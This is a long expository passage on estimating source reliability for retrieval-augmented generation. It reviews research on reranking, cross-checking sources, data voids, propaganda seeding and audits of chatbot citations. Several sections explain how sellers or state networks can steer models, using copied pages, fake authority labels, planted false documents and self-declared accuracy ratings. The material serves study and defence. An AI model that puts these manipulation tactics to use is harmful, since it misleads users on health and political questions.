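The simplest way to estimate reliability is to assign a score to each type of source. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ranked passages by

score = similarity to the query × reliability of the source type

They set the reliability values by hand: 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-written pages. The system first fetched three times as many documents as it needed, so that reranking could move up some that would otherwise have been left out.

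The test used 120 health documents and ten queries. Including reliability raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48 to 72 per cent. This gain is surprising because the researchers had labelled documents as relevant by topic alone. Reliability could raise the share only if the on-topic documents in this collection tended to come from the better-rated types, so another collection might show no gain.

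Reranking had less effect on false medical claims, which is the more important result. Ten of the documents contained such claims, which the researchers had written to resemble the queries. All ten were labelled as AI-written or users' posts, which carry heavy penalties, yet their share of the top five fell only from 32 to 28 per cent. For two queries, the number of false documents in the top five rose from one to two. The researchers think that reranking sometimes pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources and a false one took their place.

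### Checking sources against one another

A system can instead estimate reliability from what sources state. Dong and colleagues, who worked at Google, defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives for a fact, such as someone's nationality, is correct. A site with few facts therefore loses nothing as long as those few are right. If a source has accuracy A and there are n possible wrong values, their model assumes

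P(source gives the true value) = A

P(source gives a particular wrong value) = (1 − A)/n

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when there are many possible wrong answers. If a source's accuracy A is 0.8 and there are ten possible wrong birthplaces, the source is 40 times as likely to name the true one as any particular false one. For a yes-or-no question the ratio is only 4, because there is only one wrong answer and mistaken sources always agree on it.

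Nobody knows the accuracies or the facts at the start, so the method estimates each from the other. It gives every source a starting accuracy, such as 0.8, and calculates how probable each stated fact is. It then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of the facts it stated, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

Dong and colleagues also had to allow for errors made by the software that extracted facts from web pages, which were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. They applied the method to 2.8 billion extracted facts and scored 119 million pages. They checked by hand 100 of the sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank score above 0.5, so the method found many accurate sites that a measure of popularity would have missed.

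The supplement example shows how it can fail. Suppose the system has only this one question to go on. The two sellers' pages, P2 and P4, answer yes, and the regulator's page, P3, answers no. If all three start with an estimated accuracy of 0.80, the probability of yes after the first round is 0.80. The sellers' pages therefore stay at 0.80, and the regulator's falls to 0.20. After the second round, the probability of yes is 0.98, and the system rates the regulator's page as nearly always wrong.

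A real system would compare these sources on many other facts, and the regulator's record on those should protect it. But copying is a problem at any scale, because the model treats P2 and P4 as independent. Dong and colleagues described detecting copies among billions of web sources as an open problem.

Hwang and colleagues adapted cross-checking to language models in a system called RA-RAG. A model answers a set of test questions using each source's documents separately. The system then takes a weighted vote on each question and scores each source by how often its answers match the winning answers. To answer a new question, the system checks sources from most to least reliable, stops when it has found four with a relevant answer, and takes another weighted vote.

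In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 (the right answer) and three had no answer. A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018. The system had estimated the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and that of the right one at 0.89. It weights each source by multiplying its reliability by the number of sources and subtracting 1, then adds the weights for each answer. The right answer gets 4.34 and the wrong one gets 0.56 + 0.92, or 1.48.

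The researchers built these sources by mixing true and false documents, but they also tested the estimates on real sources by checking claims against Google News. For two politicians, the estimated shares of true claims were 0.18 and 0.54, while the fact-checking site PolitiFact's figures were 0.17 and 0.61. For an account that posts breaking news on X, the estimate was 0.66 and the researchers' own count was 0.74. The method made more mistakes on this account's individual posts because fewer other sources had covered them. Hwang and colleagues expect the same difficulty with specialised subjects. For example, only three sources might address a question about an obscure supplement, and two of those might be copies.

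### Ratings by people

Human raters can investigate things that are hard to compute, such as who owns a site and whether it corrects its mistakes. Media Bias/Fact Check, which many researchers use, rates about 8,000 domains, a tiny part of the web, although these sites attract a large share of readers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected sources from Google's search and AI products for questions about members of the US Congress. Even on this topic, Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings covered only about half of the sources.

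Ratings also apply to whole domains, so a newspaper's health reporting and its horoscopes get the same rating. But the three methods can support one another. Dong and colleagues got better results when they set the starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of facts that people had helped to compile, instead of starting every source at 0.8. The average squared error of their estimates of which facts were true fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The test answers also came largely from Freebase, so the improvement is probably exaggerated.

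The supplement example works the same way. If the sellers' pages start at 0.55 and the regulator's at 0.90, the probability of yes is 0.14 after the first round and below 0.01 after the second. The method is unchanged and P4 still counts as an independent source, but better starting values lead to the right answer.

### The six passages ranked by similarity and reliability

The table multiplies the similarity scores from the ranking by topic by a reliability score for each source.

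| Passage | Similarity | Reliability | Product | Rank by topic | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3, regulator's review | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 4 | 1 |
| P1, encyclopedia article | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1 | 2 |
| P6, table of raw results | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 5 | 3 |
| P2, seller's blog | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 2 | 4 |
| P4, copy of the blog | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 3 | 5 |
| P5, retraction notice | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 6 | 6 |

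A model with room for three passages now gets the regulator's review, some background and the trial data. The system filtered out both copies of the false claim without being given the right answer.

P5 still ranks last, since even a perfect reliability score would raise its product only to 0.10, well below P4's. With P2 and P4 gone, the model no longer needs P5 to reach the right answer. But if a user who has read the seller's blog asked why the assistant disagrees, the assistant could not explain, because its evidence includes neither the blog nor the retraction.

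The result also depends on accurate reliability scores. If the seller passed itself off as a government health site and received a reliability score of 0.90, P2 would rank first with a product of 0.81.

### Objections to scoring sources

Critics can object that this is circular, because a system trusts sources whose facts are right and accepts facts because trusted sources state them. The two rounds of calculation that ended with the regulator rated unreliable show that the danger is real. The usual defence is that a system can start from facts that people have verified and use a source's record on those as some guide to the rest. This works less well where few facts have been verified, which is often where users most need help.

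Reliability also varies by subject, as Wilson's account of authority implies. A site that gets every film's release date right may be unreliable on medicine. In their manual check, Dong and colleagues rejected sites whose correct facts had little to do with the site's main topic. Scoring each subject separately would address the problem but leave less evidence for each score. In Dong and colleagues' data, 74 per cent of pages yielded fewer than five facts, so they pooled pages from the same website, which makes the estimates steadier but hides differences between subjects. For medicine, where mistakes can do serious harm, a rough score for a site's medical content seems better than a precise score for the whole site.

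Institutions make mistakes too. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's scheme gives peer-reviewed work the highest score, and a retracted trial in a peer-reviewed journal would get the same score unless someone updated its label. Sources can also become unreliable suddenly, for example when someone hacks an account, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their system would not detect this until its next update.

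But a reliability score below 1 already allows for error. After the regulator said no, the reader in the example still gave the supplement a 10 per cent chance of working. A new trial whose results were 20 times as likely if the supplement works as if it doesn't would raise that chance to 69 per cent. The reader can make this correction only if the system retrieves the new trial, which is a reason to weight sources by reliability rather than exclude all those below some threshold.

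Even as a weight, reliability can keep out sources that are unknown but correct. In the hand-set scheme, an unknown source gets 0.35, less than a blog. An unknown specialist's page with a similarity of 0.95 would score 0.33 and rank below a government page with a similarity of only 0.40, which would score 0.36. The 65 trustworthy sites with low PageRank in Dong and colleagues' sample suggest that such losses could be common. One partial remedy is to treat "unknown" as missing information instead of a low rating. The system could reserve a place for a highly relevant passage from an unrated source, label it as unrated, and look for confirmation elsewhere.

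Whoever rates the reliability of sources influences what millions of people read, and judgments about the media can reflect the raters' country or politics. Leaving the ratings out wouldn't make a system neutral, since ranking by similarity favors whoever writes pages to match the query, but explicit ratings give more power to fewer people. Publishing the ratings, with reasons and a way to appeal, would at least let outsiders find mistakes. There is some agreement about what good evidence looks like in medicine but less in political news, where a single published score will not settle the dispute.

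### Questions that only poor sources answer

Multiplying a page's relevance score by its reliability helps only if a better source exists. Researchers call a topic a "data void" when searches for it return little or nothing from good sources. Whether supplement S prevents strokes is one such topic, because only sellers' pages answer it. Those pages all have the same low reliability, 0.3, so multiplying by it leaves their order unchanged and the best-matching sales page still comes first.

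A system therefore has to consider the size of the scores as well as their order. If the best on-topic passage has a product of 0.27, the system should report to the model that the search found only weak sources. The likelihood ratios support this warning because they show that the seller's yes should barely change anyone's mind.

A dispute about Russian propaganda centres on data voids. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, published more than 3.6 million articles in one year. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's arguments a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*. NewsGuard concluded that the network aims to influence chatbots more than human readers, a tactic known as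 "LLM grooming". As evidence of intent, it cited a Moscow talk in which the propagandist John Mark Dougan said that pushing Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. In April 2025 its researchers put 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 responses. Only 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent (34 responses) cited a Pravda site. All 34 came from narrow prompts that closely matched the network's own stories, rather than from prompts about broad, widely debunked claims. The researchers inferred that chatbots cite these sites when little else is available. They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

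The new study is small, with only three broad prompts, but its results suggest that NewsGuard's figure of one third is a poor guide to what ordinary users see. They are weaker evidence about intent. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that nobody else covers, and it could reach many of them by publishing millions of articles. Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes in *Talking points* that hostile states may be targeting such data voids for this purpose, and an article in Riddle likewise argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

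Whatever the motive, the risk to a search system is concentrated in narrow questions, where human ratings are least likely to exist and cross-checking has the fewest sources to compare. Even when the chatbots didn't endorse a false claim, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites presented them as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily lead a reader to conclude that the matter was open.

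### Pages written for AI search

Sellers have simpler motives than governments. Businesses have long paid for search engine optimisation to raise their pages in search results. Some companies now offer "generative engine optimisation" to get pages cited in AI answers, although Grossman and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how well it works. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, mention brands that publish AI-written lists of the "best" products and put themselves first. The seller of supplement S could publish a list called "The best supplements for blood pressure" at almost no cost.

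Ranking by reliability would make this page less effective but would also give the seller new things to fake. If the system scores sources by type, the seller can call its site an institute. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found that false documents with inflated source labels were harder to keep out of the results. If the system cross-checks sources, the seller can set up more sites like P4 that agree with P2. Human raters are harder to fool, but they usually haven't rated a new site.

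These tricks take more work than rewording a page, which is already an advantage. A system can make deception harder still by combining the methods, since the seller would then need a false identity, a set of seemingly independent sites and a record of accuracy on other facts. The record is the hardest to fake because the easiest way to get one is to publish a lot of true information.

### What assistants cite

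Three recent audits examined the sources that AI systems cite. For SourceBench, Jin, Liu and colleagues gave 100 questions to eight language models with search, three AI search tools and Google. They scored the 3,996 resulting sources from 1 to 5 on eight measures, including relevance, factual accuracy and website authority. The overall score, out of 100, gives extra weight to the content measures. The table shows six of the twelve systems.

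| System | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Author accountability | Domain authority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 4.77 | 4.43 | 4.74 | 89.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.33 | 4.51 | 3.99 | 4.33 | 83.4 |
| Gensee | 4.44 | 4.43 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 81.8 |
| Google Search | 3.95 | 4.22 | 4.13 | 4.23 | 79.9 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 3.69 | 4.08 | 4.22 | 4.18 | 78.5 |
| Tavily | 3.55 | 4.07 | 4.03 | 4.16 | 78.3 |

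Gensee, an AI search tool, had the most relevant sources, but they scored lower on author accountability and domain authority than those of Tavily, which came last overall. GPT-5 had the best sources overall, although even Google's results were slightly more relevant. So in real systems, as in the supplement example, more relevant sources can be less authoritative.

The paper's corresponding author works at GenseeAI, which makes the Gensee tool, so the tool's high relevance score should be treated with caution. The finding about authority is easier to accept because it goes against the company's interest. A language model did the scoring after being calibrated on 45 pages graded by two graduate students. On average, its scores differed from theirs by about half a point on most measures and by 0.91 on freshness, so small differences in the table mean little.

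Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, used human ratings instead. Posing as either a fact-checker or someone who already believed the claim, they asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had examined, on subjects such as health, climate change and the war in Ukraine. They classified the cited websites mainly by Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and left out websites without a rating.

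| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The rest of the rated sources fell in between. Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so about one chat in seven included at least one. GPT-4o did worst on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6 per cent of its sources were non-credible. It was also the most sensitive to wording, with an overall rate of 1.8 per cent for fact-checkers and 2.7 per cent for believers.

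GPT-5 switched to a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of its 600 chats. In those chats, 85.8 per cent of its sources were credible, compared with 69.8 per cent in the others. The model switched modes automatically, so differences between the questions in the two groups may account for part of the gap.

The two audits produced nearly opposite rankings. GPT-5 came first in SourceBench but last for credible sources in the audit by Vykopal and colleagues, while Perplexity came tenth of twelve in SourceBench and first in the other audit. The questions differed, and Vykopal and colleagues used the assistants' public websites, while SourceBench tested a Perplexity model called Sonar Pro. SourceBench also had a model grade each page, whereas Vykopal and colleagues looked up each website's reputation. A company advertising the quality of its sources could cite whichever audit ranked it higher.

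Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited pages. The detection program Pangram classified about 16 per cent of these pages as AI-written. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

These figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by AI, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material. If it missed the same share of the AI-written pages among those cited, and wrongly flagged none, the true figure would be about 23 per cent.

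A page written by AI isn't necessarily wrong, and some of the flagged pages were on government sites, including an archive of medical papers. About 97 per cent of the flagged pages were outside the 25 most-cited websites, and two thirds of the websites with any AI-written pages had only one in the sample. Ratings of well-known domains would therefore miss most of these pages, and a score for a whole website could not identify the one page on it that nobody had checked.

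## How models weigh sources that disagree

Rating sources takes work, and sellers can fake many of the signs that ratings rely on. A search system could avoid the problem by ranking passages by topic alone, labelling each with its source, and leaving the model to weigh them. If there were room for four passages about supplement S, the model would receive the encyclopedia article (P1), the seller's claim (P2), the copy of that claim (P4) and the regulator's review (P3). A careful reader would side with P3, but it is harder to establish whether a language model would do so for the right reason.

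### Conflicting pages without names

In an early test, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*) had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. For each question, they searched Google for pages on both sides and kept the most relevant extract from each page. The collection, ConflictingQA, contained 238 questions and 2,208 extracts in the version for the model Llama-2 Chat.

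The researchers showed a model two extracts with opposite answers, told it to use only that text, and recorded its answer. They ran each pair in both orders, because order can affect the result. An extract's win-rate is

win-rate = (contests in which the model gives the extract's answer) / (all contests between the extract and opposing ones)

If P2 were paired with each of ten pages that support the answer no, once in each order, and the model answered yes in 14 of the 20 contests, P2's win-rate would be 0.7.

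Another model then edited the extracts that argued for "yes". In the control version, the only change was "Thanks for reading!" added at the end. Opening an extract with a statement that it was about the question, followed by the question itself, raised its win-rate substantially. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or lowered it. A seller who words a page to match the question could therefore improve both its place in a ranking by topic and its influence on the model's answer.

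These results are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have replaced all five that the researchers tested. Even at the time, GPT-4 was an exception to the strong correlation between an extract's similarity to the question and its win-rate. *MillStone* (2025), a later test of how receptive models are to opposing arguments, rejected ConflictingQA because its prompts may strongly bias the answer.

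Wan and colleagues also withheld page addresses and publication dates, so the models could tell a regulator from a seller only by how the text read. Some disagreements depended on dates. For example, one page described the collapse of Florida's panther population and another described its recovery, and both could have been accurate when written. Ignoring references is also not clearly a mistake, since a seller can add them as easily as a regulator can.

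### Invented facts from invented sources

To measure how a source's name affects a model's answer, researchers have to rule out the influence of what the model already knows. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, did this by inventing both the facts and the sources. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two tables about a fictional person, place or product. The tables were equally plausible but differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality. One table might come from a made-up government registry and the other from a made-up social media user. The model had to choose between the two versions.

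The researchers defined preference as a change in probability:

preference for X over Y = P(answer A | A comes from X and B from Y) − P(answer A | no sources named)

If a model gives A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.70 when A comes from the registry and B from the user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. "Preference" here describes only a pattern in the model's answers.

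All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals (private people and social media users). Eleven models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but an academic title made little difference.

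This order of sources would help with the supplement question, where the regulator is right. But the experiment used invented facts, so neither answer was true and the results could not show whether the order leads to accurate answers. Schuster and colleagues hold that no single order suits every context. For example, a government can make a false claim, or a private person can be the only witness to an event.

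Most of the models rarely declined to choose. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, only one of the 13 models gave it more than half the probability, although nothing in the tables favoured either answer. Kim and colleagues gave an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, science questions with a supporting passage, then added sentences that contradicted the passage. The model's stated confidence was about 94 per cent both with and without the contradiction.

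### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues next had models weigh a government source against social media users who either outnumbered it or repeated themselves. They measured how much each condition weakened the models' original preference for the government source.

| What supported the social media answer | Average shift | Which side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
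| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Adding a second user without repeating the text moved the models by about 6 points, while repeating the text without adding a user moved them by 30, so the effect came mostly from repetition. The likelihood ratios in the previous section require nearly the reverse, since a user who repeats a statement provides no new evidence. If the result carries over to web pages, retrieving both P2 and P4 could cancel the advantage that P3 gets from being a regulator's review.

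The researchers tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore repetition. This helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order. Further training worked better. They trained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer with a repeated table as the original model had answered when the table was not repeated. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points when a government source disagreed with social media, and from 45.9 to 9.6 points when it disagreed with an unnamed source. In the second case, the underlying preference for the government source also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

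*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tests a defence that changes the evidence but not the model. The defence was tested on only one small model, with tables that were exact copies, whereas a site that copies a seller's blog may reword it. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested also had to pick an answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning. A current model with time to compare its sources might therefore notice that two of them came from the same user.

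### Familiar names

A model may have learned the reputations of real sources in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models items with the same content under different source names. The models' choices depended on the subject, as a sensible reader's would. They chose papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19 per cent when they were about computer vision.

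Other choices depended on details unrelated to quality. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 per cent of comparisons when the prompt used its usual name, but in 53 per cent when the prompt used its X handle. Models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date. Telling models to disregard the source was largely ineffective.

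A model that gives weight to a source's name will also do so when the attribution is false. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) found that four models moved further towards clearly false claims as the authority cited for them became more prestigious, with the World Health Organization at the top of the scale. The seller of supplement S could exploit this by attributing its claim to a health agency, even if the agency never made it.

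### Agents that choose shops, hotels and papers

In these experiments, researchers chose the items a model would compare. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) instead let 12 agents search the web themselves. The agents received 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results for the agent to choose from.

A model might choose one source more often only because that source has better items. To control for this, the researchers had a language model read each item's title and extract, with the source's name removed, and check which of the user's requirements the item met. They then compared items from different sources that met the same requirements, and rotated the results so that each item appeared once in every position.

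Every agent favoured some sources and avoided others in all three domains, and the agents largely agreed on which ones. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, another general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

The researchers then paired items so that one met every requirement the other met, plus one more. They counted the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from an avoided source, the agent chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time (the median across agents and domains). When the sources were swapped, it did so 2 per cent of the time. When both sources were neutral, the figure was 19 per cent.

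These figures may exaggerate the harm to users. An extract that doesn't mention free cancellation fails that requirement in the researchers' check, but the hotel may still offer it. An agent that expects Booking.com hotels to offer free cancellation could be making a reasonable guess. The comparison also doesn't prove that the name caused the choice, because items from different sites differ in ways that a list of requirements can miss.

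To address the second problem, the researchers took pairs of equally suitable items, one from a favoured source and one from an avoided source, and swapped the source labels without changing the titles or descriptions. Every agent chose the same items more often under the favoured label in every domain, so the label itself affected the choice. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation, although three of the twelve accommodation results could have been due to chance.

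### Where the preferences come from

Song and colleagues tested two explanations. The first is that models learn a shortcut in training. If the better product usually comes from one shop, a model can score well by picking that shop without reading the descriptions. They invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on 5,000 choices, always rewarding the choice of the product that better met the request. When one shop's label was on the better product 80 per cent of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70 to 75 per cent of contests between equally good products. When the share was 20 per cent, they chose it in 25 to 29 per cent of contests, and with an even split they showed almost no preference.

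An even split also largely removed an existing bias towards Amazon. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54 to 63 per cent of evenly matched contests. After training, they did so in 50 to 52 per cent.

The second explanation is that models use a source's reputation to fill in missing information. Some agents said they chose a product with no listed price because the shop was usually cheap. To test this, the researchers gave both products the same suitable price. Five models then chose the favoured shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94 per cent of the time, so the missing price explained little of its preference.

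Telling the models that the shop had no bearing on the price changed almost nothing. Telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap lowered the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points. The second statement replaces one assumption with another, and it helps only if the designer knows which source the model avoids.

Both explanations fit a model that has learned something true about sources on average and applies it too widely. A reader who knows nothing else about two health pages should probably favour the regulator's over the seller's. The mistake is to keep that preference when the content of the pages shows which is better. But shopping is only an indirect guide to how models handle factual disputes, because two products can both be suitable, while P2 and P3 can't both be right.

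### Chatbots and false narratives

A more direct test used real falsehoods and commercial chatbots. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported on an experiment with NewsGuard, the company whose earlier audit of the Pravda network other researchers disputed. The experiment covered 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

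On average, the six chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise. ChatGPT traced the numbers for a supposed petition against Taiwan's president to Chinese state media and noted that no one had audited them. This is close to how a careful reader treats a source, and much better than the older experiments would suggest.

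NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, counting a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the narrative at all. A page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search links, but the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

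Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them. So the chatbots' advantage over search links probably came more from how they used their sources than from citing fewer of these sites.

Google objected that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links, and that such questions are rare and unrepresentative. The first objection is partly fair, because NPR's three-quarters figure counts muddled answers as failures. But one of these, from Meta AI, presented an invented magazine report as genuine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped early would have missed the warning. The rarity of the questions limits what the test can show about everyday use, but rare questions matter here because they are the most likely to fall into data voids.

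In NPR's test, Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to debunk a narrative than in answers that succeeded. Those sites may have misled it, or it may have cited them because little else was available on the subjects it got wrong. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, and its sample was small, at 30 answers per chatbot.

A separate NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), suggests how much the available sources matter. It tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. The chatbots repeated the claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence for the petition against Taiwan's president when asked in English, but in Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

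Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources the chatbots rely on in each language. Training may also contribute. They cite research that found text closely matching state media in a widely used training dataset. In either case, a chatbot that could reject a claim when good reporting was available sometimes accepted it when the reporting was worse.

### One false document

Research agents, which read many documents before writing a report, have done much worse in tests that included planted false evidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document that stated a conflicting answer and kept the task, the truthful records and the search tool the same. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points in the four models that had done well without that document, and by 48 points in a different agent system built on GPT-5.4.

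*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) found a similar weakness. Planting one misleading document raised the share of agents' reports that endorsed the false conclusion from zero to an average of 54.7 per cent. The source's apparent authority and the style of presentation affected the rate, but further misleading documents added little. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found a large effect from repetition. Repetition may matter less in a long investigation, where a single document can already have most of the effect.

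The chatbots in NPR's test had an easier task in one respect, because they may have been able to find someone else's debunking online. NewsGuard had already published or prepared fact-checks of all 15 narratives. In *DRNOISE*, the agents had to work out the truth from individual records, while the false document stated its answer outright. P6, the table of trial results, is at the same disadvantage against P2.

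### Preference and reliability

A model's preferences would be a good enough guide if it favoured reliable sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 132 real news sites and reliability scores that combined several existing sets of ratings. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told each model that a named site had given a certain figure, and asked again. The figure was either the correct answer or a third, half, double or triple that number.

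A model that takes reliability into account should change its answer more when the figure comes from a more reliable site. But the correlation between a site's reliability and how much the models changed their answers was only 0.03, and for the site's popularity it was 0.07. When the researchers compared two sites on the same question, the models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51 to 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

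The design makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Reliable sites were as likely as unreliable ones to give an absurd figure, and a model that recognises a figure as absurd is right to ignore its source. But this doesn't explain why popularity had more influence than reliability. Popularity is a poor substitute for reliability, since Dong and colleagues found gossip sites that were popular but inaccurate.

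Larger and newer models were better at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it. GPT-5 did so 92 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 58 per cent. But the larger and newer models were no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. A model can resist a false claim because it can already answer the question correctly, but this doesn't help with questions it needs retrieval to answer.

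One problem is that models don't fully use the information they have about sources. When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before reconsidering their answer, the ratings correlated with the published scores at 0.41. The changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores. Asking for a rating first is an easy improvement, but both the ratings and the models' use of them remain imperfect.

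The newest models respond more clearly to a source's accuracy when the prompt states it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions the models could answer correctly, and included a source that backed a wrong answer. The higher the source's stated past accuracy, the more often the models adopted its answer. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

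But models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. On a set of questions where the suggested answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, Opus 5 adopted it 21 per cent of the time when it came from the user and 27 per cent when it came from a trustworthy source. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78 and 98 per cent. Opus 5 would therefore be less likely to accept a seller's misleading claim or a regulator's correction.

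Adjusting to a source's accuracy in the right direction is also easier than adjusting by the right amount. On a four-choice question, a source that is right 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks a wrong option at random, should multiply the odds of the option it picks by 27. A source that is right 25 per cent of the time is guessing and should change nothing, and a source that is never right should rule out whatever it picks. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Both moved substantially towards the source's choice even when the prompt gave its accuracy as 25 per cent or zero. The study shows that a model can favour better sources and still give far too much weight to bad ones, though larger models may do better.

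*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence, even when nothing in the input authenticated the source. If a page's own text could supply its accuracy rating, the seller of supplement S would write a high one. The rating therefore has to come from the search system, which can check the page's address and the source's record before the model reads anything.

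The search system also determines whether the model sees a disagreement. If only three passages fit, ranking by topic leaves out P3. A model that judged the other sources perfectly could conclude that it had no good evidence that the supplement works, but it would need P3 to conclude that the supplement doesn't.

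## What an overseer can check

The model is given a list of retrieved passages, but someone who reads the assistant's answer sees only a few sentences and some links. Suppose the answer is "Yes, supplement S lowers blood pressure", with a link to P2, the seller's blog. The reader opens the link and finds the claim there in almost the same words, so the citation is accurate even though the answer is wrong.

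An overseer is a person or system that has to check a model's answer, such as a user, a reviewer or an auditor. Overseers may want to know four things about a cited answer, but an ordinary answer with links lets them check only one well.

| What the overseer wants to know | Can they find out from the answer and its links? |
|---|---|
| Whether the cited passage supports the claim | Usually, by reading the passage |
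| Whether the source is reliable | Only partly, because it often takes research elsewhere |
| Whether the model relied on that passage | No, someone has to change the passages and run the model again |
| What the search returned and what it missed | No, this takes a record of the search and then further searches |

### From quotations to links

A passage supports a claim if it states or implies the claim. Two early systems quoted their evidence to make support easy to check. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) collected quotations as it browsed the web, and the people rating its answers could compare them with the quotations. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) gave word-for-word quotations with its answers. A program can confirm that a quotation appears on a page, so the reader only has to judge whether a sentence or two supports the claim.

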